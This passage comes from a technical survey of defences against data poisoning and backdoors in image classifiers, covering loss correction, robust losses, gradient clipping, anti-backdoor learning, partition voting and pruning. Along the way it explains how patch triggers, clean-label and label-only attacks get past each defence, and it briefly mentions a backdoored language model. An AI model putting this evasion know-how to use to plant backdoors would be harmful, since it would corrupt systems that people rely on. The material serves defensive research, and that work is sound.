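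In the example, 80% of the A images are labelled A and 20% are labelled B. Ordinary cross-entropy on these images is lowest when the network gives A a probability of 0.8, while the forward-corrected loss is lowest when that probability is 1. Both networks would predict A, so with unlimited data the correction would change only the confidence. If 60% of the A images were labelled B, however, a network trained ordinarily would predict B, and one trained with forward correction would still predict A.

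Patrini and colleagues randomly changed labels in five of CIFAR-10's ten classes, for instance from truck to car or from cat to dog. When they changed 20% of the labels in those classes, a 32-layer network reached 89.0% accuracy without correction and 89.9% with forward correction using the true noise matrix. When they changed 60%, it reached 53.6% without correction and 87.6% with it. With no added noise, the uncorrected network reached 90.1%.

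Backward correction did worse in many of these tests, despite its stronger theorem. At the 20% level it reduced accuracy to 84.4%, well below the result without correction. Patrini and colleagues suspect that inverting the matrix causes numerical problems or that the corrected loss is harder to optimise. This loss can also be negative, as in the example.

### Estimating the matrix

A defender rarely knows T. Patrini and colleagues estimate it without any clean labels, on the assumption that each class has at least one "perfect example", an input that certainly belongs to it. If x is a perfect example of class i, then the probabilities of the different labels for x are row i of the matrix. The defender therefore

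1. trains a network on the noisy labels, so that it learns to predict those labels, mistakes included,
2. finds an image to which the network gives a very high probability for class i,
3. uses the network's probabilities for that image as row i,
4. repeats this for each class and trains again with the corrected loss.

The estimate relies on the first network predicting the noisy labels accurately, which is harder when there are many classes with few images each. With 60% of the labels changed in the affected classes, forward correction with an estimated matrix reached 77.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, ten percentage points below the result with the true matrix. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with 500 training images each, accuracy was 68.4% with the true matrix, 15.9% with the estimated one and 17.1% with no correction.

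Gains were also smaller with real labelling mistakes. Clothing1M is a set of a million clothing pictures with labels from online shops. Forward correction raised accuracy on it from 68.9% to 69.8%, even though Patrini and colleagues estimated the matrix T from 50,000 images that had both clean and noisy labels. Using those 50,000 clean labels for further training then helped far more, raising accuracy to 80.4%.

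### Gold loss correction

Hendrycks and colleagues use a trusted set both to estimate the matrix and to train the final model. After training a network on the untrusted data, they run it on the trusted images of each class i and average its predictions:

Ĉ_ij = average, over trusted images of class i, of the predicted probability of label j

Ĉ is the estimate of T. A new network then trains with forward correction on the untrusted examples and the ordinary loss on the trusted ones. The method assumes that the true class gives no further information about the noisy label once the image is known. This holds whenever each image has only one possible true class.

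Averaging the network's probabilities works better than counting its top answers. If 70% of A images carry the label B, a well-trained network should give B a probability of about 0.7 on a typical A image. B is then its top answer nearly every time, so counting would put the matrix entry close to 1 rather than 0.7. Hendrycks and colleagues found this bias when they inspected the matrices.

They tested gold loss correction on three image datasets and three text datasets. The text datasets covered the sentiment of film reviews (IMDB), the sentiment of single sentences (SST) and parts of speech in tweets (Twitter). They corrupted labels at random in three ways: uniformly across all classes, from each class to one other, and, on CIFAR-100 only, among similar classes. The strength of the corruption ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the trusted set was 5%, 10% or 25% of the data. The main results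 are areas under the error curve, which amount to the average test error across all strengths. The table averages these areas, in percent, over the kinds of corruption and sizes of trusted set.

| Dataset | Trusted data only | No correction | Forward correction | Gold loss correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19.0 | 30.6 | 31.8 | 5.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 29.4 | 42.6 | 23.0 | 6.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.3 | 53.7 | 51.9 | 30.2 |
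| SST | 35.6 | 38.3 | 37.9 | 23.3 |
| IMDB | 28.5 | 35.0 | 35.9 | 22.0 |
| Twitter | 25.3 | 41.5 | 52.5 | 18.4 |

The advantage was largest when labels changed from one class to another. With 5% trusted data on CIFAR-10, the average error under this corruption was 6.6% with gold loss correction and 38.6% with plain forward correction. When most examples in a class are mislabelled, a method without trusted labels has little basis for deciding which label is correct.

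The estimated matrix also worked nearly as well as the true one, which lowered the average error by less than one percentage point in one CIFAR-100 test. The estimate should be less sensitive to a contaminated trusted set than the detector that Zeng and colleagues defeated with a single bad image. With 250 trusted images per class, which is 5% of CIFAR-10, replacing one image can change an entry of the matrix by at most 1/250.

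Hendrycks and colleagues also tested labels whose errors depended on the image. They trained a weak classifier for ten epochs and drew labels from its predictions, only 40% of which were correct on CIFAR-10. An uncorrected network still reached 71.7% accuracy, while gold loss correction reached 73.1% with 1% trusted data. With 10% trusted data, gold loss correction reached 80.8% and the uncorrected network 74.1%. On Clothing1M, with all 50,000 clean labels, gold loss correction reached 80.7% and forward correction 79.0%.

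### Losses that need no matrix

Some losses resist wrong labels without any estimate of T. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) gives the standard condition. A loss L is symmetric if its values over all c possible labels add up to the same constant, whatever the network predicts:

L(p, 1) + L(p, 2) + … + L(p, c) = C

To see why this helps, suppose a share η of labels is wrong and the errors fall equally on the other c − 1 classes. The average loss on an image of class y is then

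(1 − η) L(p, y) + η/(c − 1) · [C − L(p, y)] = [1 − ηc/(c − 1)] L(p, y) + a constant

The noise only rescales the loss and adds a constant. As long as the share of wrong labels, η, is below (c − 1)/c, where c is the number of classes, the scaling factor is positive and the minimiser stays the same. With ten classes, this would allow any share of wrong labels below 90%.

Mean absolute error, which for a labelled class y is 2(1 − p_y), meets the condition because its values always add up to 2(c − 1). Cross-entropy does not. But *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) warned that training with mean absolute error is slow, and Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, found that it can perform poorly on difficult datasets. They proposed generalised cross-entropy,

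L_q = (1 − p_y^q) / q

which approaches ordinary cross-entropy as q falls to 0 and equals 1 − p_y, half the mean absolute error, when q is 1.

These losses differ in the weight they give each example during training. The weight is proportional to 1/p_y for cross-entropy and to p_y^(q−1) for generalised cross-entropy, so it is constant when q = 1. If the network gives the labelled class a probability of 0.01, the weight is 100 for cross-entropy, about 4 for q = 0.7 and 1 for q = 1. A low probability may mean that the label is wrong, but it may also mean that the image is unusual or that training has just begun. Robust losses reduce the example's influence in every case, which is why they often fit the data less well. *Dynamics-Aware Loss for Learning with Label Noise* (2023) reports a CIFAR-100 test with 40% noise in which a network trained with mean absolute error fitted fewer than 10% of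 its training labels.

That paper also compared the losses on CIFAR-10. With 80% of labels redrawn at random, generalised cross-entropy raised accuracy from 25.8% to 61.9%. When 40% of the labels in some classes were changed to one similar class, it reached only 58.8%, compared with 75.0% for cross-entropy. The symmetry theorem does not cover this second case, because it assumes that wrong labels fall evenly on all classes.

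Newer losses try to reduce underfitting. *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019) combines ordinary cross-entropy with a noise-robust loss. Despite its name, the combination does not meet the symmetry condition, because it includes ordinary cross-entropy. *Normalized Loss Functions for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) combines robust losses so that one compensates for the other's weak fitting. The dynamics-aware loss raises q from a low starting value to 1.5 during training. A network tends to learn correct labels before it memorises wrong ones, so this schedule lets it fit quickly at first and restrains it later. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general method for making a loss symmetric and applies it to generalised cross-entropy. The guarantee still concerns uniform noise.

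### Why class-level noise is a poor model of a backdoor

In the patched CIFAR-10 example, the attacker relabels about 56 of the 5,000 images in each of nine classes as birds. For each of these classes, the true transition matrix therefore has 0.989 on the diagonal and 0.011 in the "bird" column, which makes it almost the identity. However, an airplane is labelled "bird" if and only if it has the patch. The matrix averages a probability of 1 for patched airplanes and 0 for the rest into 0.011, so it loses the link between the patch and the wrong label.

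Suppose the defender knows this matrix exactly and uses forward correction. If the network assigns probability 1 to "airplane" for a patched airplane, the corrected loss is −ln 0.011, or about 4.5. If it assigns probability 1 to "bird", the loss is zero. Learning the backdoor therefore lowers the loss by about 4.5 on each of 500 images without raising it on the rest. The backdoored model, which labels ordinary images correctly and patched images as birds, has the lowest corrected loss.

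Backward correction doesn't help either. All real birds keep their label, so the "bird" row of T⁻¹ is the same as in the identity matrix. A patched image labelled "bird" therefore has the same loss as it would without correction.

Gold loss correction should also miss the backdoor, because a trusted set can reveal labelling errors only on the kinds of image it contains. The trusted images carry no patch, so a backdoored network gives them their ordinary labels, and the estimated label-corruption matrix is even closer to the identity than the true one.

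In a clean-label attack the labels are already correct, so T is the identity and forward and backward correction both reduce to ordinary training. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) found that adding a trigger to correctly labelled images was not enough, but that the attack worked when the poisoned images were hard to classify without the trigger. The survey by Abbasi and colleagues recommends label checks for dirty-label attacks and describes clean-label attacks as far harder to detect.

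### Tests against backdoors

Robust losses might still stop a backdoor without relying on the matrix. At the start of training, the network assigns a low probability to a patched airplane being a bird. A loss that gives little weight to examples with improbable labels could prevent the network from ever learning the patch.

Direct tests of this are scarce. *Dynamics-Aware Loss for Learning with Label Noise* includes a small one, in which 100 training images (0.2% of the dataset) were given a trigger and the label of the target class. The test used two triggers, one local and one global. The table shows attack success rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

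| Dataset and trigger | Cross-entropy | Generalised cross-entropy | Dynamics-aware loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, local | 99.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10, global | 68.2 | 38.6 | 29.5 |
| CIFAR-100, local | 96.1 | 98.8 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-100, global | 49.4 | 29.5 | 17.0 |

Both robust losses lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 they lowered it by about two points, or slightly more for generalised cross-entropy.

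Generalised cross-entropy protected well against the local trigger on CIFAR-10 but gave no protection on CIFAR-100. The setting of q may be part of the reason. In the paper's label-noise experiments, the best q was 0.9 for CIFAR-10 and 0.7 for CIFAR-100, and a lower q gives poorly fitted examples more influence. If the backdoor test used the same values, the poisoned examples had more influence on CIFAR-100.

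The weaker protection against global triggers fits BackdoorBench's finding that networks usually learn image-wide triggers quickly. Neglecting hard examples doesn't help once the poisoned ones have become easy. The test covered only one very low poisoning rate and no adaptive attack. At higher rates, more examples teach the network the trigger, so the results may not carry over to the 1% rate in the patched example.

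*Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) provides a second test, in which symmetric cross-entropy is one part of a larger defence. The defence first trains most of the network on the images without their labels. It then freezes this part and trains the last layers on the labelled data with symmetric cross-entropy. Finally, it removes the labels from the half of the images with the highest loss and trains the whole network further.

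Huang and colleagues removed the components one at a time to see which mattered. They used four attacks on CIFAR-10, three with wrong labels at a poisoning rate of 5% and one clean-label attack at 2.5%.

- With features from ordinary labelled training and the rest of the defence intact, attack success was still 98% to 100%.
- With frozen features learned without labels and ordinary cross-entropy in the last layers, it fell to between 5% and 12%.
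- Replacing cross-entropy with symmetric cross-entropy brought it to between 5% and 7%.

Clean accuracy in the last two cases was only about 80% to 82%. The full defence raised it to 91% to 92%, which is 2 to 3.5 percentage points below undefended training, and brought attack success below 2%.

Most of the protection therefore came from the features, and the robust loss added a little. Huang and colleagues explain why the two work together. After ordinary training, patched images form a separate cluster, which the network can easily connect to "bird". In features learned without labels, a patched airplane lies among the other airplanes, and the last layers can hardly distinguish it from them. Its wrong label then looks like an ordinary random mistake, so the class-level noise model becomes roughly true once the features no longer show the trigger.

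An attacker might design a trigger that stands out even in features learned without labels. Huang and colleagues tried this with a trigger that could cover the entire image, and the attack succeeded only 1% of the time against the defence. They attribute this to the trigger being fitted to one trained network and not carrying over to another that starts from different random weights. An attacker may still find a better approach.

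### When only the labels are poisoned

FLIP, an attack from *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023), changes training labels but not the images. The trigger appears only when the attacker uses the model. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) reproduced the attack on CIFAR-10. With 1,500 labels changed, 3% of the total, the network classified 99.7% of trucks carrying the trigger as deer and lost about three percentage points of clean accuracy.

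This attack should be visible in a transition matrix. Of the 1,500 label changes, 1,297 were on trucks and 1,209 were to "deer", so at least 1,006 trucks were relabelled "deer". That is a fifth of the class, the same share as in the two-class example. But the theorems on loss correction do not apply, because the attacker chose which trucks to relabel. It is an open question whether correction would remove the backdoor.

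Dey and Islam tested methods that delete suspicious labels instead of correcting the loss. One of them, Confident Learning, estimates how often each class receives each label to find likely errors. They compared it with a check that measures how well each image matches the average of its labelled class. The check uses features from DINOv2, a public image network trained without labels. Confident Learning was better at ranking wrong labels above right ones on two of four pairs of classes. But on one pair, dogs relabelled as cats, the attack succeeded 2.6 times as often after retraining with Confident Learning as it did with the DINOv2 check.

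As in the experiments of Huang and colleagues, the features made a large difference. A simple check compares an image's label with those of its nearest neighbours. For dogs relabelled as cats, the chance that this check ranked a wrong label as more suspicious than a right one was 55% with features from the poisoned network, just above the 50% expected by chance, and 97% with DINOv2 features. The poisoned network's features did badly because it had already fitted the wrong labels. Training on labels does not ruin features in general, since features from a network trained on the correct labels gave 99.5%.

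When trucks were relabelled as deer, the check against class averages deleted 6% of the data and removed the backdoor. SPECTRE, the filter based on robust estimates, deleted 20% of every class and left the model with lower clean accuracy and slightly higher attack success. On the three harder pairs, about a quarter of the attack survived the class-average check.

### A matrix for every image

One remedy is to let the matrix depend on the image, so that T becomes T(x). Robust losses can already handle some image-dependent noise, at least when the mistakes have no single trigger in common. In the CIFAR-10 comparison of losses, with 40% of labels wrong in this way, cross-entropy reached 61.4% accuracy, generalised cross-entropy 81.2% and the dynamics-aware loss 85.0%.

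In principle, T(x) can describe a backdoor perfectly. For an unpatched image, it is the identity matrix. For a patched image, every row puts probability 1 on "bird", whatever the true class. Forward correction then predicts the label "bird" with certainty for every patched image, so the loss is zero regardless of the network's output and the network learns nothing from the image, which is what the defender wants. The matrix for patched images has no inverse, so backward correction is impossible and the theorem for forward correction no longer holds, but the network can still learn the real classes from the unpatched images.

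T(x) is difficult to estimate. As Khaddaj and colleagues argued about filters, the defender cannot tell from the data alone whether the patch is a trigger or a natural feature of birds. To choose the right matrix for each image, the defender must already know which images are patched, or have trusted labels for images that carry the same trigger.

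## Limiting what any training example can teach

A defender can also limit how much each training example changes the network, without deciding whether its label is right. An example that barely moves the weights does little harm, even if its label is wrong. These defences also apply to clean-label attacks, where correctly labelled pictures can do great harm by moving the weights far, and loss correction has no wrong labels to correct. They assume that poison works because a few examples have an unusually large or fast effect on the network.

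An example affects training through its gradient, the list of numbers that shows how its loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The gradient's length, or norm, and its direction determine how much and which way the example shifts the weights. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) compared the gradients of clean and poisoned examples on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. They put a white square on some pictures, labelled them "coat", and continued training a network that had already learned the clean data. At first, the poisoned gradients were much longer than the clean ones and pointed in a different direction. These differences shrank as the network learned to associate the square with "coat".

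### Clipping gradients and adding noise

Differentially private gradient descent is a training method designed to stop a model from revealing individual training examples. Hong and colleagues used it against poisoning. For each batch, the method

1. computes the gradient gᵢ of every example separately,
2. shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, by replacing gᵢ with gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖),
3. adds up the results, plus random noise with standard deviation σC for each weight,
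4. divides by the batch size and updates the weights.

Suppose a batch contains 99 clean images that each push one weight up by 0.2, and one poisoned image that pushes it down by 30. The total is 19.8 − 30 = −10.2, so the poisoned image alone reverses the direction of the update. Clipping with C = 1 limits that image's push to 1, and the total becomes 19.8 − 1 = 18.8. Noise with σ = 1 has a standard deviation of 1, which is small compared with 18.8. But if 17 of the 100 images are poisoned, the total is 83 × 0.2 − 17 = −0.4, which is negative again despite the clipping.

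A backdoor is harder to stop than this, because clean images do not push back. In the simplified formula s(x) + w · p(x), an image without the patch has p(x) = 0, so its gradient for the patch weight w is zero. If each batch of 100 contains one patched image that pushes w by the full limit of 1, the pushes add up to 500 over the 500 batches in one pass through CIFAR-10. The noise partly cancels itself out, and its total has a standard deviation of only √500, or about 22. (In practice, the push weakens as the network learns the patch.)

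The privacy guarantee weakens in a similar way. Its budget, ε, is unrelated to the share of poison. Leaving aside a small failure probability, adding or removing one example changes the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. For k examples, the factor is e^(kε). With ε = 1, that is 2.7 for one example but about 22,000 for ten, which is no protection. Many of the settings that Hong and colleagues tested added too little noise for a meaningful guarantee even for one example, so the evidence for those settings is experimental.

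In those experiments, the defence worked best against a targeted clean-label attack that added a single poisoned example while the victim retrained a model. On Purchase-100, a set of shopping records in 100 classes, clipping reduced attack success from 47% to 9%, and the model lost less than a tenth of its previous accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, attack success fell to 1% and the model lost 4% of its accuracy. The results were much worse on CIFAR-10, where clipping alone reduced attack success from 50% to 21% but the model lost 48% of its accuracy. A setting with noise gave about the same protection with a 15% loss.

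When the attacker could add several poisoned examples, clipping only raised the number needed. On Purchase-100, the average number needed rose from about one to more than five, and the attack still succeeded over 94% of the time. A linear model lost 75% of its accuracy when enough noise was added to reduce the attack's success rate to 7%.

Results against indiscriminate poisoning depended on the attack. When the number of poisoned examples was 40% of the number of clean ones, randomly flipped labels reduced accuracy by 2.8% in relative terms, and clipping cut this loss to 1.1%. Clipping did not help against a stronger attack devised by Steinhardt and colleagues, and one setting increased the loss of accuracy from 17.8% to 21.7%. The poison in that attack included 3,970 copies of a single coat picture, and clipping limits the influence of each copy but not their combined influence. Hong and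 colleagues call such poison unrealistic, and a simple check for duplicates would presumably find it.

*Amulet* (2025), which describes a software library for testing how defences interact, tried the method on a language model with three billion parameters. The method suppressed a backdoor when the number of poisoned examples was small, so a test at a single poisoning rate could make it look either excellent or useless. A tighter privacy budget suppressed the backdoor more. Accuracy fell by at most 2.0 percentage points with ε = 8 and 7.6 points with ε = 1.

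### Unlearning what the network fits first

Networks tend to learn a trigger before the real classes, so *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) treats an unusually low loss early in training as suspicious.

Its main version runs for 100 epochs:

1. For the first 20 epochs, the network trains with the loss sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ, where ℓ is the ordinary loss and γ is 0.5. If an image's loss is 0.8, training lowers it as usual. If it is 0.3, training raises it. This keeps most clean images near 0.5.
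2. The defender sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss.
3. The network trains normally on all the data for 60 epochs, to recover its accuracy.
4. For the last 20 epochs, training lowers the average loss on the remaining images and raises it on those set aside. This breaks the link between the trigger and the target class.

Backdoored images escape the barrier in step 1 because their loss falls so quickly. Cross-entropy probably helps them stay below it. At a loss of 0.5, the network gives an image's label a probability of 0.61, and the gradient on the network's scores is proportional to the remaining 0.39. At a loss of 0.01, only 0.01 remains, so the gradient available to raise the loss almost disappears. On CIFAR-10 with the BadNets patch and 10% poison, 100% of the images set aside were poisoned when γ was 0.5, compared with only 26% without the barrier.

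Setting aside 1% of the data leaves nine tenths of this poison in the training set. When Li and colleagues deleted the 1% and retrained from scratch, the attack still succeeded every time. Unlearning (step 4) reduced attack success to 3%, because every image that carries the trigger can help the model unlearn it. Unlearning can therefore work even when the list of poisoned images is too incomplete for filtering.

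The table gives average results at a poisoning rate of 10%. GTSRB is a set of German traffic sign images, and the ImageNet subset has 12 classes. Each pair of figures gives the result of training without the defence, then with it.

| Dataset | Attacks | Attack success | Clean accuracy, poisoned data | Clean accuracy, clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 97.7% → 7.7% | 83.6% → 84.8% | 89.1% → 88.4% |
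| GTSRB | 5 | 99.4% → 7.3% | 96.8% → 95.3% | 97.9% → 96.4% |
| ImageNet subset | 4 | 99.6% → 6.0% | 85.5% → 86.9% | 89.9% → 88.3% |

The gains in accuracy on poisoned data come partly from an uneven comparison. Li and colleagues used data augmentation in step 3 of their own method, but trained the undefended poisoned networks without it because it can weaken a backdoor.

Some individual results were also weaker than the averages. On CIFAR-10, attack success was still 16% for Blend, which lays a faint second image over the whole picture, and 30% for an attack that mixes ordinary features from different images. At a poisoning rate of 50%, attack success after the defence ranged from 5% to 27% across four attacks. At 70%, two of the four succeeded more than 60% of the time, though Li and colleagues point out that nobody should train on such a dataset.

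### When poison is slow or absent

*Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) found that networks learned some backdoors faster than clean CIFAR-10 images and others more slowly. Its method, BaDLoss, tracks each example's loss throughout training and removes the examples whose loss curves differ most from those of a trusted set of clean examples. It can therefore catch poison that is learned slowly as well as quickly, but it needs such a set.

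How quickly networks learn the BadNets patch depends on the setting. Li and colleagues found that networks learned it quickly, but in some of Wu and colleagues' tests they did not. Wu and colleagues suspect that augmentation disturbs the patch, and Li and colleagues left it out of the first 20 epochs, which could explain the difference. Both groups found that networks learn poison faster at higher poisoning rates, so an attacker who uses less of it should be harder to detect this way. Even so, anti-backdoor learning did well in a test with 1% poison, where six attacks succeeded between 0% and 13% of the time.

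Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, point out that some clean images have losses as low as those of poisoned images, so no fixed cut-off separates the two exactly. They retested anti-backdoor learning with larger networks. Attack success was still 56% on CIFAR-10 for WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the whole image, and almost 100% for Blend on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in many classes. Average clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 88.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 57.0% to 47.2% on Tiny-ImageNet.

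Even when the data contain no poison, the method sets aside 1% of the images and trains the network to get them wrong. On CIFAR-10 these would be 500 clean, easily learned images. Li and colleagues reported only a small loss of accuracy in this case, but *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy fell from 91.2% to 70.4% on clean CIFAR-10 and from 99.3% to 83.9% on clean GTSRB. Xu and colleagues report that the method destroyed 41 of 50 never-poisoned twins. This is a serious weakness because a defender usually does not know whether a dataset contains poison.

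Several later methods try to separate clean from poisoned data more carefully. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes one that repeatedly redivides the data into clean and poisoned pools, and another that gradually reduces the number of clean examples mistaken for poisoned ones.

Zhao and Wressnegger's own method, HARVEY, trains a network to learn the backdoor and little else. It first treats the half of the data that an ordinary network fits best as suspect. A new network trains on these suspects and unlearns the rest, and the defender uses its losses to choose a smaller set of suspects. After several rounds, the network recognises the trigger far better than the real classes. The defender then uses an earlier version of this network to recover clean images from the suspects, and trains the final model on all the data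 except the remaining suspects. The loss used for sorting is proportional to 1 − p_y, like the mean absolute error in the work on noisy labels.

HARVEY kept attack success below 2% in all the main tests, with average clean accuracy within one percentage point of undefended training. On CIFAR-10, about a third of the images it discarded were clean. The main tests all used poisoned data, so they do not show how many images HARVEY would discard from a clean dataset.

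Zhu and colleagues instead add a short branch meant to learn the backdoor in place of the main network. The branch has two or three layers and runs from the input to the final classifier. It is too simple to learn the real classes well but can learn a trigger early in training. The defender deletes it after training. On CIFAR-10, this reduced attack success to at most about 1% in most tests, and accuracy on clean data fell from 91.2% to 90.4%.

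But the branch works only with extra loss terms that push the two parts of the network apart. Without them, attack success on the main network still averaged 91% across five attacks, compared with 0.5% when Zhu and colleagues used all of them. The simple branch often learns the trigger first, but the main network learns it too unless something prevents this. More complex triggers, such as WaNet's, needed the extra terms most. Zhu and colleagues expect that attacks with more complex content could still be hard for the branch to capture.

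### Dropping examples with isolated gradients

A targeted attack may have no shared trigger for the model to learn quickly. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) studied attacks that slightly alter correctly labelled images so that their gradients resemble the gradient of one chosen test image with a wrong label. Training on the altered images moves the weights much as training on that wrongly labelled image would.

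The attacker can change each picture only slightly, so most attempts at imitation fail. When Yang and colleagues examined 500 poisoned images made for a network trained from scratch, only about 40 (8%) were responsible for the attack. Early in training, the gradients of these images moved away from those of their own class. Their gradients also differed from one another, because each image was made from a different picture. The images did not consistently have the highest loss or the lowest confidence.

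The resulting method, EPIC, first trains the network normally for a while. At regular intervals it then

1. selects a set S of representative examples in each class, chosen to make Σᵢ min over j in S of ‖∇ℓᵢ − ∇ℓⱼ‖ as small as possible, so that every example has a gradient close to that of some representative,
2. assigns each example to its nearest representative,
3. drops any representative that has no other example assigned to it,
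4. continues training on what is left.

In a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images, a setting of 10% gives 500 representatives at first. Most clean images share a representative with others and stay in the data. To save time, the method compares only the gradients at the input to the last layer.

Yang and colleagues tested EPIC on 100 versions of CIFAR-10, each with 500 poisoned images and one target. The table shows the results after 200 epochs of training.

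| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 95.0% |
| Spectral signatures | 10% | 93.0% |
| Activation Clustering | 11% | 90.9% |
| Clipped and noisy gradients | 2% | 80.7% |
| EPIC, 10% representatives | 2.3% | 92.5% |
| EPIC, 20% representatives | 1.0% | 89.7% |
| EPIC, 30% representatives | 0.7% | 87.1% |

EPIC with 10% representatives therefore protected about as well as clipping and noise, with accuracy almost 12 percentage points higher. Dropping more examples added little protection and lowered accuracy by several percentage points. In transfer learning, where the defender trains only the last layer of an existing network, EPIC reduced the success rate of another attack from 86% to 1% with no loss of accuracy.

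Patch backdoors should be harder for EPIC to defend against. If Wu and colleagues are right that patched images all change the weights in similar directions, the gradients of these images will form a cluster instead of being isolated, and EPIC may keep the images. EPIC's main backdoor test used the Sleeper Agent attack, whose poisoned images do not show the trigger. In that test, EPIC reduced attack success from 79% to 12%, but clean accuracy also fell from 94.4% to 88.3%.

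An adaptive attacker would also try to make the effective poisoned images cluster. Yang and colleagues argue that this would take a lot of computation and might weaken the attack, but they leave attacks that choose their starting images carefully for future work. The evidence so far therefore concerns attacks not designed to evade EPIC.

### Voting across separate parts of the data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit the influence of each example without looking for any sign of poison. Their method has three steps:

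1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k parts of the data, using only the example itself. For images, the rule can use the sum of the pixel values.
2. A separate network trains on each part.
3. All k networks vote on a new input. If two classes tie, the one with the lower index wins.

Adding or removing one training example changes only one part of the training data, and therefore at most one network's vote. The rule that assigns an example to a part must not depend on the other examples, or one poisoned image could move many clean ones to different parts. Training must also be repeatable, so the same data always produce the same network.

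If class c wins with n_c votes, the prediction cannot change as long as the number of added or removed examples is at most

ρ = ⌊(n_c − max over c′ ≠ c of [n_c′ + t_c′]) / 2⌋

where t_c′ is 1 if class c′ would win a tie with c and 0 otherwise. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down.

Suppose 50 networks vote on a CIFAR-10 photograph of a bird. "Bird" gets 29 votes, "airplane" gets 10, and the other classes share the remaining 11. "Airplane" has a lower index than "bird", so ρ = ⌊(29 − 11)/2⌋ = 9. In the worst case, nine poisoned examples switch nine votes from "bird" to "airplane", and "bird" still wins by 20 to 19, but a tenth could make "airplane" win by the same score.

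Altering an image counts as removing one example and adding another, so it can affect two parts. The guarantee for this photograph therefore covers only four altered images out of 50,000, compared with 500 in the earlier backdoor example.

The drawback is that each of the 50 networks learns from only about 1,000 images, and 21 of them got this bird wrong. In the experiments, single networks averaged 56.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the vote reached 70.2%, far below the 90% or more that one network normally reaches when trained on all the data. The last column of the table gives the number of added or removed examples the method can tolerate while guaranteeing a correct prediction for at least half of the test images.

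| Dataset | Parts | Clean accuracy | Examples tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | none |

With more parts, the attacker must change more votes, but each network is less accurate. This trade is worthwhile for handwritten digits, which a network can learn from a few dozen examples. On CIFAR-10, the networks lose so much accuracy that the winning margins shrink. With 1,000 parts, fewer than half of the predictions are correct even without poison.

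Steinhardt and colleagues' certificate limits the average loss, whereas this one protects individual predictions. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it also applies to images with a trigger, provided that the trigger would not fool a model trained without poison. It guarantees only that the vote will be the same as it would have been with clean training data.

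The method loses much less accuracy if the attacker can change only labels. Every network can then learn features from all the images without their labels, and the method divides only the labels among the networks. With 1,000 parts, this version had 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392 changed labels. The FLIP attack that Dey and Islam reproduced changed 1,500 labels, which is more than any vote among 1,000 networks can be guaranteed to withstand.

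*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by reusing each example in several networks. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least n clean examples to predict an input correctly, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a dataset of size N. If n were 1,000 on CIFAR-10, the limit would be around 50 poisoned examples, up to a constant factor. If the conjecture holds, voting with the most data-efficient learner is already close to the best possible defence, and large improvements would have to come from networks that learn the same task from fewer examples.

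## Pruning the neurons that carry a backdoor

A developer who downloads a finished network can no longer filter its training data or change how it was trained, but can try to repair it by pruning neurons. Engineers originally used pruning to make networks smaller and faster, and found that they could remove many neurons with little loss of accuracy. Its use as a defence is based on the assumption that a backdoor relies on neurons that are inactive on ordinary inputs.

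A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias. In many image networks it outputs the total if this is positive and zero otherwise, and a neuron whose output is zero is idle. (Most of the networks in this section are convolutional, which means that they slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. "Neuron" here usually means everything that one filter outputs, also called a channel.)

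Pruning assumes that a backdoor relies on neurons that are idle on clean inputs. In the simplified formula s(x) + w · p(x) for the score of "bird", s(x) is the score from the ordinary content and w · p(x) is the extra score from the patch. If a single neuron computes p(x), it is idle on every image without the patch, and deleting it removes the extra term without changing s(x). *BadNets* reported that triggered images activate neurons that clean images leave idle. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) found the same in networks that recognise faces and spoken digits.

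### Fine-pruning

Liu and colleagues turned this observation into a defence with four steps:

1. Run the network on clean inputs and record the average activation of each neuron.
2. Delete neurons one at a time, starting with the quietest, and measure clean accuracy after each deletion.
3. Stop when accuracy falls below a chosen limit.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

They pruned only the last convolutional layer, where deletions have a larger effect on the network's behaviour.

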